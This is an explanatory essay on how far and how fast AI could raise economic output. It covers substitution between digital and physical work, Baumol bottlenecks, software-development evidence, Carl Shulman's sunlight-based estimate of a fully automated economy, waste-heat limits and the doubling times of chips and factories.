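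Small differences in σ greatly change how far output can rise. Increasing σ from 0.5 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from a doubling of output to about a thousand-fold increase. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but if half of spending goes to digital work, a thousand-fold rise in output requires a million times as much digital work. Above 1, the economy could in principle keep growing with no physical work, which is hard to believe because people need food.

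The ceiling limits the level of output, but growth can still be fast before output gets close to it. Near the ceiling, output can grow only as fast as physical work does.

### The Baumol effect

Under the same formula, when one industry becomes much more productive than the others, its prices fall. If people do not want proportionally more of its products, it shrinks as a share of the economy, and industries with slow progress come to account for most spending. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol.

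Farming is the usual example. Agriculture made up most of GDP in many pre-industrial societies and makes up 1 to 2 percent in the United States today, so another doubling of farm productivity would do little for American growth. Food behaves like an input with σ below 1. But a sector's share of the economy does not always shrink when its prices fall. Epoch AI contrasts farming with the British textile industry, whose share grew after powered looms and spinning machines made cloth cheap, because people bought so much more of it. Cloth at that time behaved like an input with σ above 1.

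The next table starts again with half of spending on digital work and keeps physical work fixed.

| Amount of digital work | Output if σ = 0.5 | Digital share of spending | Output if σ = 2 | Digital share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| today's | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 33% | 1.46 | 59% |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 9% | 4.3 | 76% |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 1% | 30 | 91% |

If σ is 0.5, most of the gain in output comes from the first increases in digital work. Raising digital work from 100 to 200 times today's level adds only half a percent to output, because by then almost all spending goes to physical work.

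The economist Charles Jones, who helped build the model Clancy relied on in the Asterisk debate, often illustrates this with software. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk he gave with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, puts the gain from infinitely productive software at about 2 percent of GDP, roughly what the country spends on software now. The CES formula gives the same answer at σ = 0.5, but only 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use in their own paper.

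The effect might outlast full automation. In an interview with Epoch AI, Philip Trammell describes how new goods start out expensive and rare, take up more of people's spending as they get cheaper, and then take up less once people have enough of them. GDP growth at any time would then depend mostly on goods that machines do not yet make in abundance. He would find it strange if this pattern held growth near today's rate indefinitely, but he can imagine it keeping the official growth figure modest for a while, even as the world changes quickly.

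### How much work is digital

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46 percent of all wages. Epoch AI later counted tasks instead of jobs, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify every task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It found that people could do 34 percent of the tasks remotely, but that the top five tasks were all remote in only about 13 percent of occupations.

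The two results differ partly because standards changed in the pandemic, when doctors could see patients by video because the alternative was not seeing them at all. But few jobs are purely digital by the task count, so an AI that does only digital work would take over parts of most jobs and all of relatively few.

In the formula, a is a share of spending, so the share of wages is a better guide to it than the number of tasks. The choice between these measures affects the ceiling on output far less than the value of σ does. With σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, the ceiling is 1.5 times today's output if 34 percent of work is digital and 1.9 times if 46 percent is.

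Epoch AI estimates the effect of automating all remote work by assuming that 34 percent of work is remote, that AI multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the people it replaces move to other tasks. US GDP then roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. If this took a decade, growth would average about 7 percent a year in the cautious case and over 25 percent in the optimistic case. Epoch AI considers the optimistic case more likely.

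In the optimistic case, physical work hardly limits output, so projected GDP depends mostly on the assumed number of remote workers. With these inputs, the formula gives about 31 times today's GDP for 100 times as many remote workers, and about 300 times for 1,000 times as many.

### What is known about σ

Nobody has measured σ between digital and physical work directly, so economists borrow estimates from other comparisons.

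Epoch AI gets its highest estimate of σ, 12.9, by fitting the CES formula to data from the pandemic. About a third of American workers began working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and some of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Epoch AI warns readers not to take the exact estimate seriously.

A simpler explanation may be that much office work never needed an office. Accountants working from home did the same digital work as before, while nurses, farm workers and warehouse staff mostly kept going to work. The pandemic would then be weak evidence about whether office work can replace nursing. Epoch AI answers that this would not change its conclusion, because a larger digital share also means larger gains from automation. But those gains have a limit. If 60 percent of work were digital and σ were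 0.5, output could reach at most 2.5 times today's level, far short of tenfold.

Another comparison is between workers with and without a college education. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put σ between 1 and 3, but that the true value may be closer to 4 because researchers tend to publish the lower results. Education is a poor proxy for digital work, however, because surgeons and dentists are highly educated but work with their hands, and call-centre staff need no degree. For a pessimistic case, Epoch AI uses substitution between food and all other goods, where economists often set σ at about 0.5.

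Many economists would not call 0.5 pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ between tasks at 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Studies of how easily machines replace labour across the economy mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values include cases where a machine takes over a task from a person, so Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between tasks must be harder still. With σ at 0.3 and Epoch AI's other assumptions, automating all remote work would raise GDP by about 50 percent.

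Their second piece of evidence is the share of private-business income that goes to computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but that share rose to only 4.3 percent in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is the Baumol effect in the most digital part of the economy, and it suggests that σ is below 1.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle value of 0.5 for a model published by Anthropic's research institute. This value comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and the paper notes that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

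For the next few years, the low estimates seem better supported, because the high ones rest on comparisons that only loosely separate digital from physical work. Over a longer period, σ is probably higher, since firms can redesign products and workplaces around whatever has become cheap. All the estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and quantities, so they provide little evidence about an economy with a thousand times as much digital work. The ceiling depends so much on σ that any precise figure for this stage mostly reflects an assumption about its value.

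### Why growth has not risen yet

Computers have improved for decades while growth in rich countries has stayed flat or fallen. Wiblin raised this as an objection in the 80,000 Hours interview, and Shulman answered that computers could do only a small part of the economy's tasks. They replaced the people who used to do arithmetic for a living, and the world now does billions of times as much arithmetic. That arithmetic is not worth billions of times those people's wages, because the activities that use it did not grow by as much.

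When a country's population doubles, by contrast, it gains managers, cooks and builders as well as people who can do arithmetic, so output can double too once there are enough buildings and machines. Shulman also points out how little computing power there has been compared with human brains. He treats an Nvidia H100 chip, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, as roughly comparable to a brain. By that measure, adding 10 million chips in a year to a world of 8 billion people would increase total brainpower by about 0.1 percent.

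Jones explains the past in much the same way. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls tasks like this decision weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The slides for his talk of the same title suggest that electricity, computers and the internet may have kept growth from falling below 2 percent, in which case AI might do the same for a few more decades.

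According to Shulman, the computer industry's revenue has historically grown by perhaps a fifth of a doubling each time computing power doubled. He expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI learns to do more kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect weak links to keep limiting the returns for decades. Unlike most claims about explosive growth, Shulman's can be checked along the way. If AI is becoming a general substitute for workers, computing's share of income should stop falling and start to rise.

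Slow adoption also limits AI's effect on growth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside a few uses such as coding. They point to the time firms need to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it, during which productivity often dips before it rises.

Some growth may also be missing from the statistics. A study from August 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, finds that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. The missing income comes from selling chips, so it doesn't show whether the chips' users become more productive.

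### Bottlenecks in software development

Programming is entirely digital and was one of the first jobs in which people used AI heavily, so it shows what happens when AI speeds up some tasks but not others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had them.

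The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows activity after developers adopted all of them, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Stage of development | Activity with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
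| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because only the commits figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, explains that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software. Without them, commits rose by 140 percent, still more than four times the rise in releases.

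Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. Somebody has to review the code, test it and decide that it is ready, and these steps sped up much less than writing the code did. Four large app marketplaces show a further bottleneck after release. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, though by very different amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

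The researchers did not assign the tools at random, although they checked that adopters and non-adopters had followed similar trends beforehand. They could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and they could not see the software that companies write for internal use, which is a large part of the industry.

The study is good evidence that a large gain in one task can produce only a small gain in output, but weaker evidence about an economy in which AI does all digital work, because reviewing and testing code are digital too. Developers in the study still did this work because the tools were not good enough or because teams had not reorganised. If later systems can review code reliably, this bottleneck will go away, and the remaining ones will be customers' limited attention and any physical work the software supports.

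### The last tasks matter most

Weak links make the early effects of automation small and the late effects large. With σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − a) times today's level, where a now stands for the share of all work AI can do, physical work included. That ceiling is 2 times today's output when AI can do half of all work, 10 times at 90 percent, 100 times at 99 percent and 1,000 times at 99.9 percent. Automating the first 90 percent raises the ceiling by nine times today's output, and automating the next 9 percent raises it by another ninety. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth speeds up towards the end even if AI takes over tasks at a steady pace.

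Task lists may hide this even more than the formula suggests. Trammell gives an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Suppose she has to explain something to him in an email and then discuss it in a video call. AI could write the email faster than she can, but she would have to learn its choice of words before the call, so it is quicker to write the email herself. A researcher counting tasks would conclude that AI can do half of this job, yet it saves her no time. Once AI can also handle the call, it can take over both tasks at once. Trammell concludes that AI's effects on growth could come later and more suddenly than task counts suggest.

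Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone, and they expect this to take a long time. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. These results are preliminary and rest partly on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. Their analysis of the past is more informative. If machines had improved at their actual pace since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, 87 percent of the growth in US total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. This suggests that improving machines at tasks they already do adds little to growth, as the CES ceiling also implies.

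Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, objects to treating the set of necessary tasks as fixed. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The objection has some force. A horse-drawn economy needed blacksmiths and stable hands, but people replaced the horse instead of automating those jobs. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing an old task, such as ploughing with a tractor instead of an ox, but not for a task becoming unnecessary.

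### How long this stage could last

Shulman considers the Baumol effect the most important objection that economists raise, but thinks many versions of it implicitly assume that AI cannot do some human jobs. An AI that can learn any human job can learn marketing, management and entrepreneurship, so companies' need for these as well as research is not a valid objection. He says that several capable economists who first rejected explosive growth had been imagining AI that could not do many jobs, and that some of them changed their minds when they considered AI that could do them all.

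This is a good answer to objections about full automation. But an economy in which AI can do only digital work still has a ceiling, and Shulman does not claim otherwise. He argues that the ceiling is high and that this digital-only stage will end.

He thinks the ceiling is high because most wages do not pay for lifting and moving things. An AI could see and hear through a worker's phone and tell the worker what to do, so that someone without training could do much of what an engineer or a doctor does now. If this raised the share of work that AI can do to 80 percent, and everyone else moved into the remaining physical work, output could reach 25 times today's level with σ at 0.5, or about 10 times with σ at 0.3. The ceiling also rises in proportion to what each physical worker produces, so AI that redesigned factories and doubled output per worker would double the ceiling. But instructions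 are not always enough, because some work, such as surgery, also takes manual skill that a beginner lacks.

High prices for physical work would also help remove the bottleneck. If digital work is nearly free and physical work is scarce, almost all spending goes to physical work, so anyone who can automate it stands to earn a great deal. Millions of AI researchers would be available to work on the problem. If the main obstacle in robotics is software, as Aschenbrenner believes, abundant digital work is what is needed to overcome it.

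One reason to expect a longer stage is that physical experiments take time. A researcher can think of a better robot hand in an afternoon, but someone then has to build it, test it until it wears out and build the next one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several economic studies which conclude that if some steps in research are hard to speed up, they limit what AI can contribute to the rest. Korinek and colleagues find that AI adds little to growth through new ideas before 2030, partly because physical tasks still hold back research, though they call their estimate a likely lower bound.

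Trammell adds that research can only be divided among so many people. However many engineers a factory brought in to improve its assembly line, there is a limit to what they could achieve in five minutes. But he thinks this limit exists partly because each person in a large team understands only a small part of the project. A large AI system could take the whole project into account, which might relax the limit faster than anything has before.

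Physical capital could also limit growth, since even digital work needs chips that somebody has to make and power. Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to become the slowest-growing essential input once AI can do all cognitive work. They also expect the share of income that goes to the owners of this capital to rise towards 100 percent. Until there are enough robots, manual workers might do better than office workers.

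However, a shortage of machines, unlike a shortage of people, slows growth without capping output, because more machines can be built. Output is capped only while some necessary task needs a human body. The optimists have the better argument here, because animals show that strong, dexterous bodies are physically possible, and nobody has given a good reason why engineers could never build them.

Their case for a short stage is weaker. It requires AI to solve robot control, factories to produce robots in large numbers, and firms to rebuild their workplaces around them, all within a few years. The software study suggests that reorganising around a new tool takes time even when no physical work is involved. Shulman concedes that without robots the expansion would eventually stop, with every human worker doing physical tasks for an AI. He thinks skeptics should argue about how fast machines could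 multiply once robots can build them, and he imagines a skeptic who argues for a doubling time of two or four years instead of one year. Even doubling every four years would mean growth of 19 percent a year.

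## Carl Shulman's estimate of how large a fully automated economy could become

Once robots can build more robots, a shortage of workers no longer limits the economy. Growth can continue until it runs into something machines cannot make more of, such as sunlight, land or the planet's ability to get rid of heat. Shulman has estimated how large the economy could be at that point, which is a separate question from how quickly it could get there.

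Shulman is an independent researcher who studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and Harvard and law at New York University. In 2023 he was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He gave his estimate in long interviews rather than in a paper. Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast released in June 2023, introduces his general method, and the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours contains the calculation. People round figures when they talk and seldom give sources or margins of error, so the estimate needs more checking than a published one would. The checking is easier because the calculation consists of a few multiplications.

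Shulman goes beyond full automation by assuming that AI and robots match the abilities of the most capable people while using no more energy than a human brain and body. A brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body, brain included, on about 100. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 20 watts of electricity costs a fifth of a cent an hour, so one cent would power five hours of expert thinking, for which an American firm might now pay $500.

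### From sunlight to workers

About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and the world uses energy at a rate of the order of 10^13 watts. Shulman supposes that people capture 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight. Shared among 8 billion people, that is 1.25 to 2.5 million watts each, which he rounds down to a million. The rest is division:

- 1,000,000 watts ÷ 20 watts = 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI per person
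- 1,000,000 watts ÷ 100 watts = 10,000 human-sized robots per person

These are alternatives, because each would use up the whole million watts. Someone who wanted both could have 25,000 brain-equivalents and 5,000 robots.

Shulman then estimates the value of the AIs' mental work. An AI needs no sleep, schooling or retirement, so it can work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, each brain-equivalent does $876,000 worth of work a year, and 50,000 brain-equivalents per person do $43.8 billion worth. Shulman says "more than $50 billion" because he rounds $876,000 up to nearly a million. He considers $100 an hour conservative, since some executives, financiers and AI researchers earn over $1,000 an hour.

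### Checking the figures

The world's energy supply in 2025 was more than 600 exajoules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. An exajoule is 10^18 joules and a watt is one joule a second, so this is about 1.9 × 10^13 watts, or 2,400 watts per person. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the sunlight reaching Earth at 5.47 million exajoules a year, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts.

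| Quantity | Shulman's figure | Check | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | order of 10^13 watts | 1.9 × 10^13 watts | measurement |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 watts | 1.7 × 10^17 watts | physics |
| Share captured | 5 to 10% | a million watts each takes 4.6% | engineering hope |
| Power for one brain's work | 20 watts | about a fifth of the body's energy | biology for a brain, engineering hope for a computer |
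| Power for one body's work | 100 watts | 2,000 kilocalories a day is 97 watts | biology for a body, engineering hope for a robot |
| An hour of skilled work | $100 | millions of Americans earn more, he says | valuation |
| Skilled work per person per year | over $50 billion | $43.8 billion | valuation |

Shulman's arithmetic and physics are sound, and he rounds some figures up and others down. His result depends mainly on the engineering.

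Capturing 5 percent of the sunlight, or about a million watts per person, would take solar panels over about a quarter of the planet. According to NASA, clouds, air and bright surfaces reflect 29 percent of incoming sunlight, the atmosphere absorbs 23 percent, and the Earth's surface absorbs the remaining 48 percent. Panels on the surface would mostly have to use that 48 percent. The quarter figure assumes they turn 40 percent of it into electricity, the lower end of the 40 to 50 percent Shulman has in mind. Land covers only 29 percent of the planet, but Shulman would put many of the panels on floating platforms, since most sunlight falls on the oceans. Panels in the sunniest places would also need less room.

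The H100, the Nvidia chip that Shulman compares to a brain, also uses far more power than one. Nvidia rates its most powerful version at up to 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20 watts, and the chip has less memory than a brain. With chips like that, a million watts would run about 1,400 brain-equivalents instead of 50,000. The software would also have to get as much out of each operation as a brain does. Shulman says it does not yet, although in recent years image recognition and language models have come to need only a hundredth of the computation to perform about as well as earlier ones.

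The 100-watt figure for a human body is an average that includes sleep, and a person doing heavy work uses several times as much. But electric motors waste less energy than muscles, so 100 watts is still a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for a working robot.

The $44 billion is what the same labour would cost at today's wages, not a forecast of income. Skilled people earn $100 an hour because they are scarce, and Shulman expects the price of such work to collapse long before anyone has 50,000 tireless experts.

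The estimate also leaves out materials. Ten thousand 50-kilogram robots for every person on Earth would amount to 500 tonnes of machinery per person. Shulman answers that miners have so far coped with shortages by using poorer ores and better methods, and that abundant energy would let them go further. He gives no figures for this, and the supply of some metals may limit the economy's size before the supply of sunlight does.

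### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, it has to get warmer. Shulman thinks this limit would be the hardest to engineer around. He says that nuclear power could supply enormous amounts of energy without any solar panels, but that too many reactors would eventually boil the oceans.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy use at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to GDP, a thousand-fold rise in GDP would bring it to about 40 watts per square metre. By comparison, the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap 2.7 watts per square metre today, and NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget* puts the sunlight that the Earth absorbs at about 240.

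Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple formula:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3), and T₀ is today's average temperature (288 kelvins, or 15 °C). The exponent is one quarter because a body's radiation increases with the fourth power of its temperature. If Q is 40, the warming is about 11 °C.

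This is probably an underestimate, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would amplify the warming. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with a climate simulation of the heat released by industrial regions in 2100, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They also cite ecological models in which a rapid rise of about 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and research suggesting that a rise of 12 °C could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for mammals, including humans.

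Solar energy would add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The only extra heat comes from light that the panels absorb and the planet would otherwise have reflected. For perfectly black and efficient panels, Balbi and Lingam put this extra heat at 30 percent of the energy captured. A thousand-fold rise in energy use would then add 12 watts per square metre and warm the planet by 3.6 °C.

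Real panels would add more heat per watt of electricity. One that turns 40 percent of sunlight into electricity absorbs 2.5 watts of sunlight for every watt it delivers, so by the same reasoning it adds 0.75 watts of heat. However, Balbi and Lingam treat a panel as if it replaced an average patch of the planet, including the clouds, which account for most of the sunlight the planet reflects. Panels floating on dark ocean might add hardly any heat, because they would absorb little more sunlight than the water does, while panels on bright desert sand would add much more.

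The other option is to use less energy per unit of output. Since the first of the Statistical Review's 75 editions, world energy use has risen sixfold while the world economy has grown fourteenfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. Energy use therefore rose by about 0.68 percent for every 1 percent of growth. If that ratio held, a thousand-fold rise in GDP would take only about 110 times as much energy.

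| Energy use, as a multiple of today's | Added heat if from nuclear power (W/m²) | Warming | Added heat if from ideal solar panels (W/m²) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 times (GDP rises thousand-fold, past trend continues) | 4.4 | 1.3 °C | 1.3 | 0.4 °C |
| 420 times (Shulman's million watts per person) | 17 | 5 °C | 5 | 1.5 °C |
| 1,000 times (energy use rises in step with GDP) | 40 | 11 °C | 12 | 3.6 °C |

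Waste heat therefore leaves room for a thousand-fold rise in GDP on Earth, but not by building a thousand copies of today's economy and powering them with nuclear reactors. Energy use per unit of output has fallen in the past, but that trend may not continue. Much of the fall came as rich economies shifted towards services, and an economy of computers and robots could need more energy per unit of output. Nachtrieb and Smith find that AI's electricity use has recently grown by about 15 percent a year, much faster than the economy.

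If heat does become the limit, the heat released by one country's power stations would reduce how much other countries could safely release, as carbon emissions do now. Shulman suggests that governments might allocate heat quotas, perhaps by population or past economic contribution.

### Into space

The heat limit is the main reason Shulman expects much of the economy to leave the planet eventually. He says the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room for waste heat as Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures imply a similar ratio, with the Sun giving off 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts. Shulman multiplies his Earth budget by as much as a billion, which gives up to 50 trillion brain-equivalents per person. That would take about 2 percent of the Sun's output.

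Sending the power down to Earth would add to the planet's heat, as Balbi and Lingam point out, so people would have to use it where they collected it. This would work for computers, which could orbit the Sun and send back only their results, such as the design of a new drug, but not for housing, food or transport. Output could therefore grow enormously in space while the supply of physical goods on Earth stayed within the limits in the table.

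Early plans of this kind exist. Nachtrieb and Smith report that the rocket company SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. One of the two works for SpaceX's competitor Blue Origin, which would also gain if industry moved into space.

Compounding growth would reach even these distant limits quickly. Energy use would have to double fewer than nine times from today's level to reach a million watts per person, which would take less than nine months at the one-month doubling time that Shulman thinks energy supply could reach. Going from all the sunlight that falls on the Earth to all the light of the Sun takes another 31 doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, moving from the Earth to the whole output of the Sun would allow only about 133 more years of growth. They take the 15 percent rate from data centres,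 which used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so it is a poor guide to growth in total energy use over a century. But their more general point, that explosive growth in physical output can only be temporary, holds at any growth rate.

### The argument from biology

Shulman thinks engineers could build a computer that does a brain's work on 20 watts, although they have not done so. The brain itself runs on that much power, so the laws of physics must allow such efficiency.

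Biology is strong evidence of what is physically possible, but it doesn't guarantee that manufactured machines can be as efficient. A brain grows from a single cell and repairs itself, while a chip comes from a factory full of specialised machines. We also can't infer from biology what matching it would cost, and the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to produce the human brain are little guide to how long engineers would need. Engineers have already surpassed biology in some areas. Shulman notes that solar panels convert a much larger share of sunlight than plants do, so living things are not always the best that physics allows.

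Wiblin also asked why, if the Earth could support 50,000 brains' worth of thinking per person, evolution has left so much energy unused. Shulman answered that plants capture around 10^14 watts, several times what civilisation uses but only about a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the planet. Most of the ocean has little life because nutrients sink to the bottom, and deserts have little because they lack water. People can pump nutrients up and desalinate seawater, which plants and animals cannot organise themselves to do. This convincingly explains why the energy is still available, but it does not show that capturing it would be cheap.

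The estimate is weakest on manufacturing. Fifty thousand brain-equivalents for each of 8 billion people is 400 trillion. In Patel's interview, Shulman says that existing factories make tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. At 40 million a year, with one chip for each brain-equivalent, making enough would take 10 million years. The estimate therefore depends on whether the factories themselves can multiply, which the energy calculation doesn't cover.

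The general conclusion is more certain than the exact number. Even if people captured only 1 percent of the sunlight and computers never got more efficient than an H100 at 700 watts, each person would still have the equivalent of about 310 brains working around the clock. Shulman's estimate could be 100 times too high and the economy could still become far larger than today's, provided that AI can do the work at all.

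### Declining returns to intelligence

Wiblin also asked whether greater intelligence might soon stop being useful. A brain a hundred times the size of a human one might forecast events only slightly better, because the world is chaotic.

Shulman agrees about forecasting. He expects that an economy a trillion times as large as today's could predict local storms perhaps a week further ahead. But he says his estimate hardly depends on AI being cleverer than people. Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's because Japan has many more people doing similar things, not because they are more intelligent. Similarly, an economy with more machines of human ability can produce more without superhuman insight.

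Shulman expects some gain from AI systems being more able than human workers. In his rough figures, wages double and then quadruple as education rises from partial high school to a university degree and then a graduate degree. He finds it plausible that an AI trained on what would take a person a million years to read would earn 4, 8 or 16 times as much as a typical graduate, but not 10,000 times. AI systems already play chess and Go far better than the best humans, so human ability is not the upper limit in every field.

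In the interview with Patel, Shulman answers a similar objection, that research gets harder. Over the period covered by Bloom and colleagues' data, the computing power a dollar buys rose about a million-fold, while the research effort needed to keep it rising grew 18-fold. That is 20 doublings of output for about four of input. If computers did the research, each doubling of computing power would supply far more researchers than the next doubling needed. This is the evidence behind the doubtful figure of about 5 for returns to chip research.

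The comparison with Japan answers Wiblin's objection well, but it supports a smaller economy than Shulman's headline figures suggest. Japan has more of everything than Singapore does, including homes, power stations, factories and cooks. A million watts per person is 420 times today's energy use, so at today's efficiency it would support about 420 copies of the present economy. The 50,000 brain-equivalents are a much larger multiple, but they would have only 420 times as much energy to work with. Any growth beyond 420-fold would have to come from using that energy more efficiently or making more valuable things with it. That may well be possible, but it depends on improvement rather than copying, so declining returns matter again.

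### "This sounds completely whack"

Wiblin also objected that this picture "sounds completely whack" and that the future will probably be more boring. Shulman replied that today's world would seem just as absurd to our ancestors. Earth once had about 10 million people or close relatives of people, with stone axes and little else, and now has 8 billion people with an enormous quantity of goods. Growth has also sped up over the long run. He thinks it would be stranger if progress stopped here, especially since living things show that much better performance is possible. He would also be surprised if little else changed when the number of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs went from millions to billions or trillions.

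The reply shows that strangeness alone is weak evidence against a forecast. But it doesn't support Shulman's forecast, because the same defense could be made for any extravagant prediction, including the many that failed. The earlier transformations also took centuries or millennia, which gave people time to adapt, while Shulman's picture is hard to believe partly because the change would be so fast.

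Wiblin doubted that countries that now struggle to build a dozen nuclear plants a year could build thousands every couple of months. Shulman answered that the workforce would grow along with the task. Building one power plant for every 10,000 people is no harder in a large population than in a small one, and the same is true of robot workers.

Shulman takes local opposition to construction more seriously, but expects competition to overcome it. If the United States blocked construction and the United Arab Emirates could raise its income a hundredfold by allowing it, he thinks the Emirates would go ahead and others would follow. Nuclear power is the usual counterexample, because many countries restricted it even though it is safer than coal. Shulman replies that nuclear power offered those countries only slightly cheaper electricity, whereas the great powers built nuclear weapons or relied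 on an ally's because they feared being left defenceless. He accepts that an agreement among the great powers could slow the expansion considerably.

People might also choose to leave much of the available energy unused. Shulman says a very rich society could keep its oceans free of floating solar panels and send its heaviest industries into space. Panels on 5 percent of the world's land would supply about 60,000 watts per person at 40 percent efficiency, which is 25 times today's energy use. That would run 3,000 brain-equivalents per person at 20 watts each, or 86 if each needed 700 watts, as an H100 does.

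## How fast robots, factories and power supply could multiply

Energy use would reach Shulman's ceiling of a million watts per person in about 200 years if it grew by 3 percent a year, but in less than nine years if it doubled every year.

Once robots can do all physical work, growth depends on how long the whole system of mines, power plants, factories, chips and robots takes to build a copy of itself. Researchers at Forethought call the resulting surge an industrial explosion.

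### Why the slowest part sets the pace

If the owner of a machine reinvests its earnings as they come in, output doubles in 0.69 times the machine's payback time (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). A payback time of one year therefore gives a doubling time of about eight months.

But each kind of machine needs others in order to multiply. Suppose robots and chips could double every three months, while power plants needed 18 months to generate enough energy to double their own number. Factories could run on spare electricity for a while, but once that ran out, any extra robots would stand idle. The whole economy could double every 18 months at best, and probably more slowly, because power plants also have to supply everything else.

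Delays also slow growth. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, gives a simple model of this in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays on how fast an automated economy could grow:

r = q × e^(−r × L)

Here r is the continuously compounded growth rate, q is the yearly output of one unit of capital, and L is the number of years between paying for a machine and using it. The table applies the formula to two payback times.

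| Payback time (1/q) | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 18 days | 13 days | 4 months |

With no delay, cutting the payback time by 90 percent also cuts the doubling time by 90 percent. With a one-year delay, it cuts the doubling time by only about 60 percent. So even if a machine pays for itself in a few weeks, the economy may take longer than that to double.

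### Chips

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman estimates doubling times from how quickly different machines could pay for themselves. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000. If it could do skilled work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous use.

Chips would cost more if production had to double quickly, because chip makers normally spread the cost of a factory over many years of output. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes more chips than any other, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To pay for a second set of factories out of one year's sales, it would need about $170 billion in revenue, so prices would have to rise to 2.4 times their current level. Even at 2.4 times its current price, an H100 would still earn back its cost in a month.

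Doubling every month would be much harder. TSMC sells less than $6 billion worth of chips a month, so paying for the new factories within a month would require an 18-fold price rise. An H100 would then cost over $540,000 and take more than seven months to earn that back. Shulman does not do this second calculation, but on his figures the shortest time in which both the chip and the factories could pay for themselves is about three months.

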